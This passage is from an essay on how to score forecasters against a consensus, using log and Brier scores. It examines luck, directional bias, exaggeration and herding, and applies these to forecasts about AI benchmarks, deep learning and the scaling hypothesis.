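The log scores in the table differ from Simon M's because, as a commenter pointed out, Simon M used a faulty formula. It deducted 6.64 points for Alexander's 90% forecast that the Dow Jones index would finish above 35,000, which it did, but only 2 points for the market's 50% forecast. Applying the standard formula to the same probabilities doesn't change the order.

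The market's lead over Mowshowitz could easily be luck. It averaged 0.024 per question, but the differences varied so much between questions that the standard error, the typical size of the error in such an average, was 0.023. The lead over Alexander was 0.066, with a standard error of 0.041, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive.

Simon M also constructed part of the "market" himself. Some of the probabilities came from betting sites, but others came from Metaculus, where forecasters don't bet money. For a major flare-up in the war between Russia and Ukraine, he started with a Metaculus forecast of 32% on a related question and halved it to fit Alexander's wording. He used option prices and past volatility to estimate the chance that one cryptocurrency would outperform another. These are reasonable ways to fill gaps, but nobody could have traded at the resulting probabilities.

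The forecasters' numbers also contained mistakes. Simon M's spreadsheet lists Alexander's forecast on the Ukraine question as 32%, but he had published 20%. Correcting this hardly changes his average. Simon M also used an outdated copy of Mowshowitz's post, so the spreadsheet had Mowshowitz at 50% instead of 20% on whether medical authorities would recognize vitamin D as a covid treatment. That error changed Mowshowitz's mean Brier score by 0.011, nearly half of his final gap with the market.

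Mowshowitz objected that "buy to 60%" meant he thought the chance was at least 60%, so the scores used some probabilities he had never stated. He also found it strange to lose points on questions where he had correctly told people to bet against Alexander.

The three didn't have the same information. Astral Codex Ten records that Alexander tried not to look at prediction markets, though he already knew some of the prices. Mowshowitz saw all of Alexander's numbers, chose which to adjust, and looked up prices for some questions. Simon M collected the prices last, so traders could have read both men's forecasts, although Alexander doubted that they had. Alexander reasonably called the comparison slightly biased against him. The result supports the claim that the market was a good source of probabilities more strongly than the claim that Mowshowitz was a better forecaster than Alexander.

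Forecasters who can see the market price don't always make good use of it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the best AI system had a Brier score of 0.109 on one set of questions. The market price, which was in the system's prompt, scored better, at 0.096. The AIA Forecaster system, which also had the price, scored 0.075, so it improved on the price. To discourage copying, Metaculus hides its combined forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

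### When some of the numbers are missing

An evaluator who knows only a range for the consensus can score the whole record at both ends of that range. Suppose the consensus on Tom's first question was between 40% and 80%. His total relative log score is between −1.42 and −0.42 bits, and his total Brier gain is between 0.11 and 0.43. He is behind the consensus on the log score and ahead on the Brier score anywhere in that range, so more research into the consensus on that question wouldn't settle who did better.

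When the consensus on several questions is a range, the high end gives the forecaster less credit if the event happened, and the low end gives less if it didn't. Using the worse end for every question gives a lower limit on the total, but it may mean assuming that the evaluator misread "unlikely" in opposite directions on different questions. It is also worth calculating the total with one consistent reading of each phrase.

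Sometimes the forecaster gave only a range. Mitchell and Ferro proved in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that applying the Brier score to the range's midpoint is proper only if the available ranges are equally wide. Suppose forecasters must choose between "remote" (0–2%) and "unlikely" (2–30%), whose midpoints are 1% and 16%. Someone who believes 5% should answer "unlikely", but expects a better score from "remote" because 1% is closer to 5%. Mitchell and Ferro derived corrected scores for unequal ranges.

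The evaluator has to leave out questions with no usable numbers, and should identify them without looking at the outcomes. Dropping Tom's fifth question would change his total from −1.00 to +1.32 bits.

### How many questions it takes

For any record, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap. A computer draws questions at random from the record, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the record contains, and then recalculates the mean difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results show roughly how far luck could have moved the score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of AI models this way, using the Brier differences on questions that both models answered.

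It is also possible to work out in advance how many questions a record would need. Suppose the forecaster's probability p is always correct and differs from the consensus by d. The average Brier gain is then d², and single results vary around it with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). For the expected gain to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold, the record needs:

Number of questions = 16p(1 − p) / d²

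| Forecaster | Consensus | Average Brier gain | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 3 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.04 | 100 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 400 |
| 16% | 8% | 0.0064 | 336 |

The first figure is rough, because the approximation is poor for so few questions. A forecaster with these edges would miss the threshold about half the time, and would need about twice as many questions for an 80% chance of reaching it.

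The last row has the probabilities from the Olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Even if 16% had been exactly right, it would have taken hundreds of such bets to show this convincingly. Edges over a busy market are about as small. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test for AI forecasting systems, estimates them at 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. Detecting an edge of that size takes roughly 130 to 400 questions when the probabilities are near 50%. A small edge over informed opinion on AI is therefore very hard to demonstrate, but someone who is often right against a nearly unanimous consensus can demonstrate an edge with a handful of forecasts.

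These numbers are valid only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. Even Simon M's 19 questions included two about the Dow and three about cryptocurrency prices, so they provided less evidence than 19 unrelated questions would have.

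## Telling skill from luck, bias and exaggeration

A forecaster can beat the consensus without having better judgment. Some are lucky. Others expect fast progress on every question, so they do well whenever progress is fast. Others overstate how much they disagree with the consensus, because a lone correct forecast attracts attention. An evaluator can check for all of these, but only with a record that includes the forecaster's misses.

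### Luck

Suppose 200 people each pick a different event that the consensus puts at 5%, and each gives it a 50% chance for no good reason. If the consensus is right, about ten of the events will happen. Each person who picked one of those gains log₂(0.5/0.05) = 3.32 bits relative to the consensus, which would give that person ten times as much weight as the consensus. The other 190 lose log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.93 bits each, so the group's total is about 143 bits below the consensus.

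Few people hear about the 190. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that most predictions we remember were wildly unexpected and then came true, and that the people who made them have a strong incentive to keep reminding everyone.

A success is still some evidence of judgment. Suppose ten of the 200 have real insight, and half of the events they forecast happen. On average, they produce 5 successes and the other 190 people produce 9.5, so about a third of the successful forecasters have insight, compared with 5% of the whole group. If everyone makes a second forecast of the same kind, an average of 2.5 people with insight and 0.5 without it succeed both times, so about 84% of the people with two successes have insight. If only one of the 200 has insight, that share is 33%. The strength of two successes as evidence therefore depends on how rare insight is and how many people were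 trying.

Tests of AI forecasters also need to account for how many forecasters are tested. On ForecastBench, AI systems see the market price for some questions before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) counted 527 forecasters on the site by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no edge would pass a test that each had a 5% chance of passing by luck. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 527 tests each forecaster needs a result that luck would produce about once in 10,500 tries.

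Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that one participant in a 2026 survey of superforecasters expected that, with enough evaluations, an AI system would eventually pass ForecastBench's human benchmark by chance.

### Economists who predicted extreme outcomes

In 2010, the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang published evidence that a correct extreme forecast can be a sign of poor judgment. They used economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*, and counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast.

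*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, while the others missed by 17.4%. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the last period of the data, when he was one of the few to predict high inflation. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

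Fang explained in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme calls. This overreaction produces both their successes and their errors. Suppose, for example, that a quantity follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two analysts read the same report, which gives the true value plus an unrelated error of the same typical size. Half of the variation in the reported figure is noise, so the best forecast is half of that figure. The careful analyst halves it, and the excitable one repeats it in full.

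When the true value is 2.5, the excitable analyst forecasts more than 2 about 69% of the time, compared with about 7% for the careful analyst. But the excitable analyst's average squared error over all cases is twice as large. Anyone who looked only at who had predicted the extreme result would usually pick the worse forecaster.

A reviewer at Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, questioned why the study used data only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 rather than a longer or more recent period. The reviewer also argued that the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between a forecaster's extreme calls in extreme periods and their average error, was partly built into the measure. Someone who often strays far from the average will make extreme calls in more of the extreme periods and will also make larger errors.

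The complaint about the period is fair, since three years can't show how these economists would have done in a crisis. The second point describes the problem more than it refutes the finding. If the number of successes mostly measures how often someone makes extreme forecasts, it is a bad way to choose an adviser. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in errors, so some people who made correct extreme calls may have been good forecasters. Denrell went too far in saying that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all. That would be true only if informed and uninformed people were equally likely to succeed when they made bold predictions.

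### Counting every departure from the consensus

To check for luck, the evaluator scores every forecast on which the person clearly disagreed with the consensus. The evaluator first decides how large a disagreement has to be to count, such as odds at least three times higher or lower. They then collect all the dated forecasts that qualify, whatever happened next, and add up the relative scores.

Selecting cases by their outcome can make even a very bad forecaster look good. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster always made the best possible forecast, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51 and the best forecaster's was 0.64. In the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error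 was 1.16 and the best forecaster's was 1.35. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster said, which avoids this problem.

In a Daily Speculations discussion of Denrell and Fang's study, Rudolf Hauser asked about a forecaster who predicted the 2008 financial collapse for good reasons but got the timing wrong. The forecaster would have been wrong for several years, yet anyone who listened would have avoided the disaster. Hauser thought such a forecaster might be worth listening to.

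Scoring probabilities solves much of this problem, because a forecaster who is early loses little if they admit to being unsure about the date. Suppose the consensus gives a crash a 5% chance each year, and the crash comes in the fifth year. A forecaster who said 20% every year loses 0.25 bits relative to the consensus in each of the four years without a crash and gains 2 bits in the fifth, finishing one bit ahead. A forecaster who said 90% every year finishes 8.8 bits behind.

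### Directional bias

Even a complete record can mislead if the same belief scores well on most of the questions. Directional bias is a tendency to expect faster, or slower, progress than others do on every question. When progress is surprisingly fast, forecasters who always expect fast progress will repeatedly beat the consensus, even if they can't tell which developments will be fast.

The best data come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved others' forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

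Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks or contests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column is calculated from the superforecasters' figures.

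| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' odds × 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 26% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 21% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 46% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 7% |

Imagine someone who knew nothing about these tests but thought that AI was moving fast, and said 20% for all four outcomes. Compared with the superforecasters, that person gains:

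log₂(20/9.3) + log₂(20/7.2) + log₂(20/20.1) + log₂(20/2.3) = 1.10 + 1.47 − 0.01 + 3.12 = 5.7 bits

If the questions were independent, this would justify weighting the person 52 to 1 over some of the world's best forecasters. The same four answers score 0.3 bits worse than the experts' answers.

The questions weren't independent, because the same improvements in AI systems raised the scores on all of them. Epoch AI notes that results on several newer benchmarks are also correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying capability.

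A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow. Each of the four outcomes has a 60% chance if it is fast and a 4% chance if it is slow. The consensus gives fast progress a 10% chance, and a bolder forecaster gives it 30%. Their probabilities for each outcome are:

Consensus: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 9.6%

Bold forecaster: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 20.8%

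If all four outcomes occur, the odds favor the bold forecaster over the consensus by 3 to 1. The two disagree only about whether progress will be fast, and the bold forecaster gave fast progress three times as much probability as the consensus did. The four outcomes make it almost certain that progress was fast, so more outcomes of the same kind wouldn't raise the odds. Treating the four as independent would wrongly give odds of (20.8/9.6)⁴, or 22 to 1.

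Evaluators rarely know how closely the questions in a set are related. A cautious method is to average the relative scores within each group of related questions and count the average as one result. The person who said 20% four times then gets 1.4 bits, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. This method gives too little credit if the questions were partly independent, so both totals are worth reporting.

The last column of the table is another check. On average, the experts' odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen) were about 3.4 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying all of the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 gives a reference that matches the experts' average optimism about AI but adds no information about any particular test. The experts beat the real superforecasters by 6.0 bits in total but this adjusted reference by only 0.1, so nearly all of their advantage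 came from expecting more progress in general.

That expectation was correct, and the experts deserve credit for it once. Four questions are also too few to rule out that they knew something more detailed, since one adjustable number can easily fit four pairs of forecasts.

Questions on which progress was slow are a better test. In climate technology, the experts in the tournament also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and both groups were too optimistic. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

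Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The climate and AI experts may have been different people, so this looks more like specialists expecting too much of their own fields than like one person's bias. To judge an individual, the evaluator would want forecasts of slow developments as well as fast ones.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so these short-term results are little help in judging forecasts on larger questions. Another question about AI resolves in 2030, when Nick Bostrom will be asked whether artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave 1% to a "yes" and the experts 9%. A "yes" would give the experts another 3.17 bits relative to the superforecasters, but much of that would be credit for a belief that had already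 raised their score.

### Whether the consensus still underestimates AI

How much credit a forecaster deserves for predicting fast AI progress depends on whether informed people at the time were still underestimating it. In 2021, they clearly were. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual best score was about 50%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts did worse than the forecasters. In mid-2022, researchers expected it to take years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

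*The AI Risk Spectrum* presents this as a consistent pattern over more than ten years, but forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 people, most of them optimistic about the speed of AI, with the year-end results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
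| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be luck. Against this reference, a general belief in fast progress would have improved scores on questions about hacking and revenue but lowered them on questions about fixing software and public concern.

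The survey is also a small test of directional bias in named forecasters. Staff at the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting very rapid progress, did well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413 and Thomas Larsen 16th. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall, and 8th among the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised several of the starting scores. They did best on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose less than the median forecast. They did worst on software and research tasks, where they predicted too much progress. They evidently did more than predict faster progress on every question. However, their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so an independent scorer would make the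 result more convincing.

Some later forecasts were again too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

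A reader pointed out that this was less dramatic than it sounds. The four leading models had each solved only one of the 15 problems before, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no AI had solved before. The experts' forecasts were still far too low for the question they answered, but the jump was partly due to the small size of the test.

The panel also forecast the time horizons of AI models, as measured by METR, which tests AI capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In April and May 2026, experts expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts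 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Even successful forecasters had trouble keeping up. In January 2026, when the horizon at a 50% success rate was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the models had nearly mastered its set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that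 measurement was becoming even harder.

Forecasts that fail early are a biased sample. When a question asks for the best score by a deadline, a forecast can be shown to be too low before the deadline, but too high only once it has passed. Milestone questions work the same way. The only errors anyone can find in the 2026 and 2030 forecasts before their deadlines are therefore underestimates. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because its benchmark questions all ran to the end of the year, and it shows errors in both directions.

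In 2022, superforecasters were more cautious about AI than experts were, but in the 2026 survey this was reversed. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. An evaluator correcting for directional bias therefore has to estimate it again for each group and date, and can't reuse the factor of 3.4 from 2022.

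### Exaggeration

Some forecasters disagree with the consensus more in public than in private. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty, but a prize for coming first gives forecasters a different aim.

Suppose 100 people all believe that an event has a 20% chance, and the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, with ties splitting it equally. If everyone says 20%, each can expect 1% of the prize. If one person says 19% instead, they have an 80% chance of winning all of it, so people have a reason to misreport their beliefs. The contest reaches an equilibrium when 80 people say 0% and 20 say 100%, because each can then expect 1% of the prize and nobody gains by switching. If the event happens, 20 people will appear to have known it would, although they believed the same thing as the other 80.

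Real contests have more questions and more varied opinions, but the pressure to exaggerate is similar. In 2007, the decision researchers Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that forecasters who want to beat a rival, and not just score well, should usually push their probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

Public attention can encourage exaggeration more than a prize does, because it often arrives only if the event happens. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters judged only after disasters have a reason to overstate the chance of disaster. If the event occurs, a forecaster who believed the chance was 5% gets a log score of −4.32 for reporting 5% and −0.15 for reporting 90%. If nobody checks when the event doesn't occur, the forecaster faces no penalty for exaggerating.

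According to The New Yorker, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that pundits who give the most interesting interviews tend to get more press coverage, although being interesting is only weakly related to accuracy.

To check for exaggeration, the evaluator can ask how much of the forecaster's disagreement was justified. In Tom's 20 forecasts, the consensus said 10%, he said 90%, and 60% of the events happened. In odds, that is 1/9 for the consensus, 9 for Tom and 1.5 for the results. Tom multiplied the consensus odds by 81, but the results supported multiplying them by only 13.5. On a logarithmic scale, the justified share of his disagreement is:

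log(13.5) / log(81) = 0.59

With varied forecasts, the evaluator finds the share that would have given the best total log score. A share near 1 means the forecaster's stated disagreement was about right, and a share near 0 means it contained no useful information. Tom's 0.59 means he knew something but overstated it. Listeners could move about three-fifths of the way from the consensus to his future forecasts, though the exact share is very uncertain after only 20 results.

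A low share can't show whether someone exaggerated deliberately or was sincerely overconfident. Private bets, and forecasts made before the person became well known, may help tell the two apart, because the person had less reason to exaggerate for an audience. Either way, anyone deciding how far to trust the next forecast would make the same correction.

### Herding

Reputation can also push forecasters towards the consensus, because they rarely suffer for being wrong along with everyone else but may look incompetent if they are wrong alone. *Competitive Dynamics in Forecasting* describes why this should affect less skilled financial analysts most. They have no special insight, so copying the consensus may make their forecasts more accurate as well as protect their reputations.

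In 2006, the economists Ottaviani and Sørensen analyzed both pressures. In their models, a contest leads forecasters to exaggerate what is distinctive about their information, while a wish to appear well informed leads them to stay closer to prevailing opinion than they should. The justified share can also show when a forecaster stayed too close, because a share above 1 means the forecaster was right to disagree and should have disagreed more.

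Herding also distorts the reference. Suppose most researchers privately give a breakthrough a 30% chance, but say 10% in public because they don't want to sound like enthusiasts. If the breakthrough happens, a colleague who publicly said 30% gains log₂(0.3/0.1) = 1.58 bits over the published consensus, but nothing over what the others privately believed. The colleague was more candid than the others but showed no better judgment. This is another reason to prefer anonymous surveys to published forecasts.

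## Claims of credit about deep learning

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use neural networks, and people often get credit for having expected this or blame for having doubted it. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network does its task well. Someone who was "right about deep learning" may have made any of four predictions:

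1. Neural networks would work at all, which many researchers still doubted in 2008.
2. They would lead the field, which was uncertain in 2012.
3. Making them larger would give them general ability, a minority view as late as 2020.
4. They would be hard to understand and make safe, which some people predicted throughout.

Yudkowsky's defenders usually cite the fourth prediction and his critics the second and third, so both sides may be right.

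### Whether neural networks would work

Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a 1957 network, could learn only very simple distinctions. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it couldn't learn to recognize when exactly one of two inputs was on. Networks with more layers can do this, but researchers couldn't train them well until someone invented backpropagation, which Yudkowsky dates to 1974. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the network's error, then changes every weight slightly to reduce that error.

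By 2008, such networks were clearly useful for some things. Yudkowsky, who was no enthusiast, wrote that backpropagation worked well on a wide class of problems. Geoffrey Hinton showed a network in a 2007 lecture at Google that had learned to read handwritten characters mostly from unlabeled examples. If informed people gave modest successes like these a 95% chance, a forecaster who gave them 100% gained only log₂(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits.

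It was much bolder to predict that researchers would train large networks with many layers to do hard tasks. Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI, as saying that people in machine learning "simply didn't think that neural networks could do much". Sutskever's confidence dates from 2010, when James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch. Branwen remembers almost universal pessimism in 2008 and admits to having shared it.

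Recollections are weak evidence, but hindsight bias probably doesn't explain these two, because it normally makes the winning side seem more popular than it was. However, both Sutskever and Branwen look better if the field was pessimistic, since that makes Sutskever seem far-sighted and Branwen's doubts seem excusable.

Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks through this period, and later shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work. They deserve a great deal of credit for the ideas, but their credit as forecasters is harder to measure. Their careers show that they thought the method was worth pursuing, but not how likely they thought it was to succeed. If the field gave the bolder prediction a 5% chance, a pioneer who privately gave it 20% gains 2 bits, and one who gave it 80% gains 4. The three also helped make the prediction come true, which is better evidence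 of their skill as researchers than as forecasters.

They may not have been contrarians compared with the public. Yudkowsky complained at the time that people outside AI treated neural networks as the obvious revolutionary idea, and had done so for 30 years.

### Whether they would lead the field

Around 2012, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed participants in AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors, and received 170 responses. They asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose more than one approach.

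| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Architectures that combine several cognitive abilities | 42% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Systems based on logic | 21% |

Neural networks came fourth among the 17 options, so they were neither a fringe idea nor the favorite.

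These shares aren't probabilities. Respondents chose about 4.7 options each, and about 8% of all choices were neural networks. If respondents divided their confidence equally among their choices, the group gave networks roughly an 8% chance of being the most important approach. If everyone who chose networks was sure of them, and nobody else gave them any chance, the group gave them about a 40% chance. A forecaster who said 60% and was right gains between log₂(0.6/0.4) = 0.6 and log₂(0.6/0.08) = 2.9 bits over the group. The gain is positive across this rough range, so early believers in neural networks deserve some credit relative to this group.

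The exact date matters because anyone who became enthusiastic in 2013 had much better evidence than someone who was enthusiastic in 2011. Shortly before the survey began in November 2012, a network built by Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By May 2017, *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (Scherer, 2017) was describing how breakthroughs in deep learning had made AI rapidly more sophisticated. Predicting in 2016 that neural networks would lead the field was therefore hardly contrarian.

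### Legg's dated forecasts

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published dates and probabilities for human-level AI unusually early. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that he expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

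Müller and Bostrom collected several polls from the same period, which show how early these dates were.

| Group | Year | Respondents | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference | 2006 | 123 | More than 50 years away |
| Artificial general intelligence conference | 2009 | 21 | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence Conference | 2011 | 35 | 2050 |
| Highly cited AI authors | 2013 | 29 | 2050 |
| All of Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |

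The 2011 poll is the fairest comparison because its question had the same wording as the one in Legg's interview. Legg's date was 22 years earlier than that group's. The 2006 question was instead about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is a high standard, and 41% of respondents answered "never". The 2009 question was about passing a Turing test. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that the people in that poll were probably selected for optimism, yet Legg's date was 12 years earlier than theirs.

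Legg's 50% forecast for human-level AI by the end of 2028 will be easy to score once the year is over. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022 and 50% by 2040, so their figure for 2028 lies in between. If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2028, Legg gains up to log₂(0.5/0.1) = 2.3 bits relative to the group. If it doesn't, he loses up to log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.8 bits. If the group's probability rises evenly between 2022 and 2040, it is 23% for 2028, and Legg gains 1.1 bits or loses 0.6.

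Legg's 2009 interval was riskier than his 2011 answers, which gave only a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050. If the probability outside the 2009 interval is split equally between earlier and later dates, Legg gave about a 95% chance by 2036, while the survey group gave less than 50%. He would lose at least 3.3 bits relative to the group if human-level AI hadn't arrived by then, and gain at least 0.9 if it had. Since Legg wrote at the end of 2011 that his prediction was unchanged, an evaluator should calculate his score once with the 2009 interval and once with the 2011 answers.

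In the same post, Legg said he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems. This is his clearest early prediction about learning systems. By the end of 2019, researchers had rudimentary learned versions of these abilities, but apparently not in one system. One commenter thought DeepMind's Gato qualified, but it came out in 2022. The commenter also thought that someone could have built such a system by 2019 if they had tried hard, but Legg had predicted that it would exist. If "expect" meant 70%, the miss has a log score of log₂(0.3) = −1.7 bits. The surveys above didn't cover this prediction, so it has no relative score.

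Branwen later wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about deep learning's prospects and timing. But in Branwen's account, Legg relied half on trends in computing power and half on discoveries in neuroscience, and the neuroscience contributed little to today's systems. Legg can get full credit for the dates but less for the explanation.

### Whether scaling would give general ability

Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis* on 28 May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. The essay defines the strong scaling hypothesis roughly as the claim that once researchers have a suitable type of network, they can simply train ever larger ones and more sophisticated behavior will emerge.

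Some of the ingredients had support much earlier. About a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose faster hardware or large datasets, though they may not have thought these were enough. The large 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers provides dates for human-level AI but no estimate of whether scaling would produce it.

The essay is evidence about opinion in 2020. Branwen described the hypothesis as very unpopular, and thought that Google Brain and DeepMind didn't believe in it the way Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. Advocates have reason to exaggerate how isolated they are, but the 2022 survey of language researchers supports Branwen, since only 17% agreed with a strong statement about scaling. If agreeing meant giving the statement at least an even chance, the group's average probability was between 8.5% and 58.5%. Someone who gave it 80% would gain between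 0.5 and 3.2 bits over that average if it came true.

Deciding whether the strong hypothesis has come true is harder. Large networks can now win Olympiad gold, but their developers improved the algorithms and training methods as well as making the networks larger. An evaluator can't score the hypothesis until its supporters and critics agree on what would count against it.

Branwen also deserves less credit for predicting GPT-3 than the essay's reputation suggests, because the essay came out after GPT-3. In it, Branwen admits having been highly skeptical of scaling on first becoming interested in AI, and having expected diminishing returns by the time models reached GPT-3's size. Branwen credits earlier believers in scaling, and mentions nobody who had predicted quantitatively where the new abilities would appear.

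The essay's most precise forecast extends a formula for a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text:

Loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computing power used in training, in units that make it about 3,640 for GPT-3. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model trained with 1,000 times more computing power. Branwen answered the question of what larger models would learn with "I don't know". The loss forecast is easy to score, but people want to give credit for predicting what larger models would learn.

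Another forecast in the essay failed. Branwen thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their research philosophies because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", but they did both. If "unlikely" meant a probability between 5% and 30%, the log score is between −4.3 and −1.7 bits. Most contemporaries may have agreed with Branwen, since many dismissed scaling altogether. If they gave an arms race a 10% chance, Branwen's score relative to theirs is between −1.0 and +1.6 bits.

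Anyone scoring the essay should use a copy saved in 2020, because the current version includes later additions. One passage refers to a time "a quarter year on from GPT-3", so it must have been written after the publication date, and an editor's note from October 2025 answers one of the original questions.

By 2022, Branwen was complaining that people now called scaling boringly obvious and asked who could ever have doubted it. Some informed people had doubted it. *Larger Language Models May Disappoint You* predicted that bigger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and that little would come of their weak abstract reasoning. The post gives no probability, but its prediction is specific enough to be wrong. The Olympiad results count heavily against the prediction, although the post's author could reply that developers had added special training in reasoning by then.

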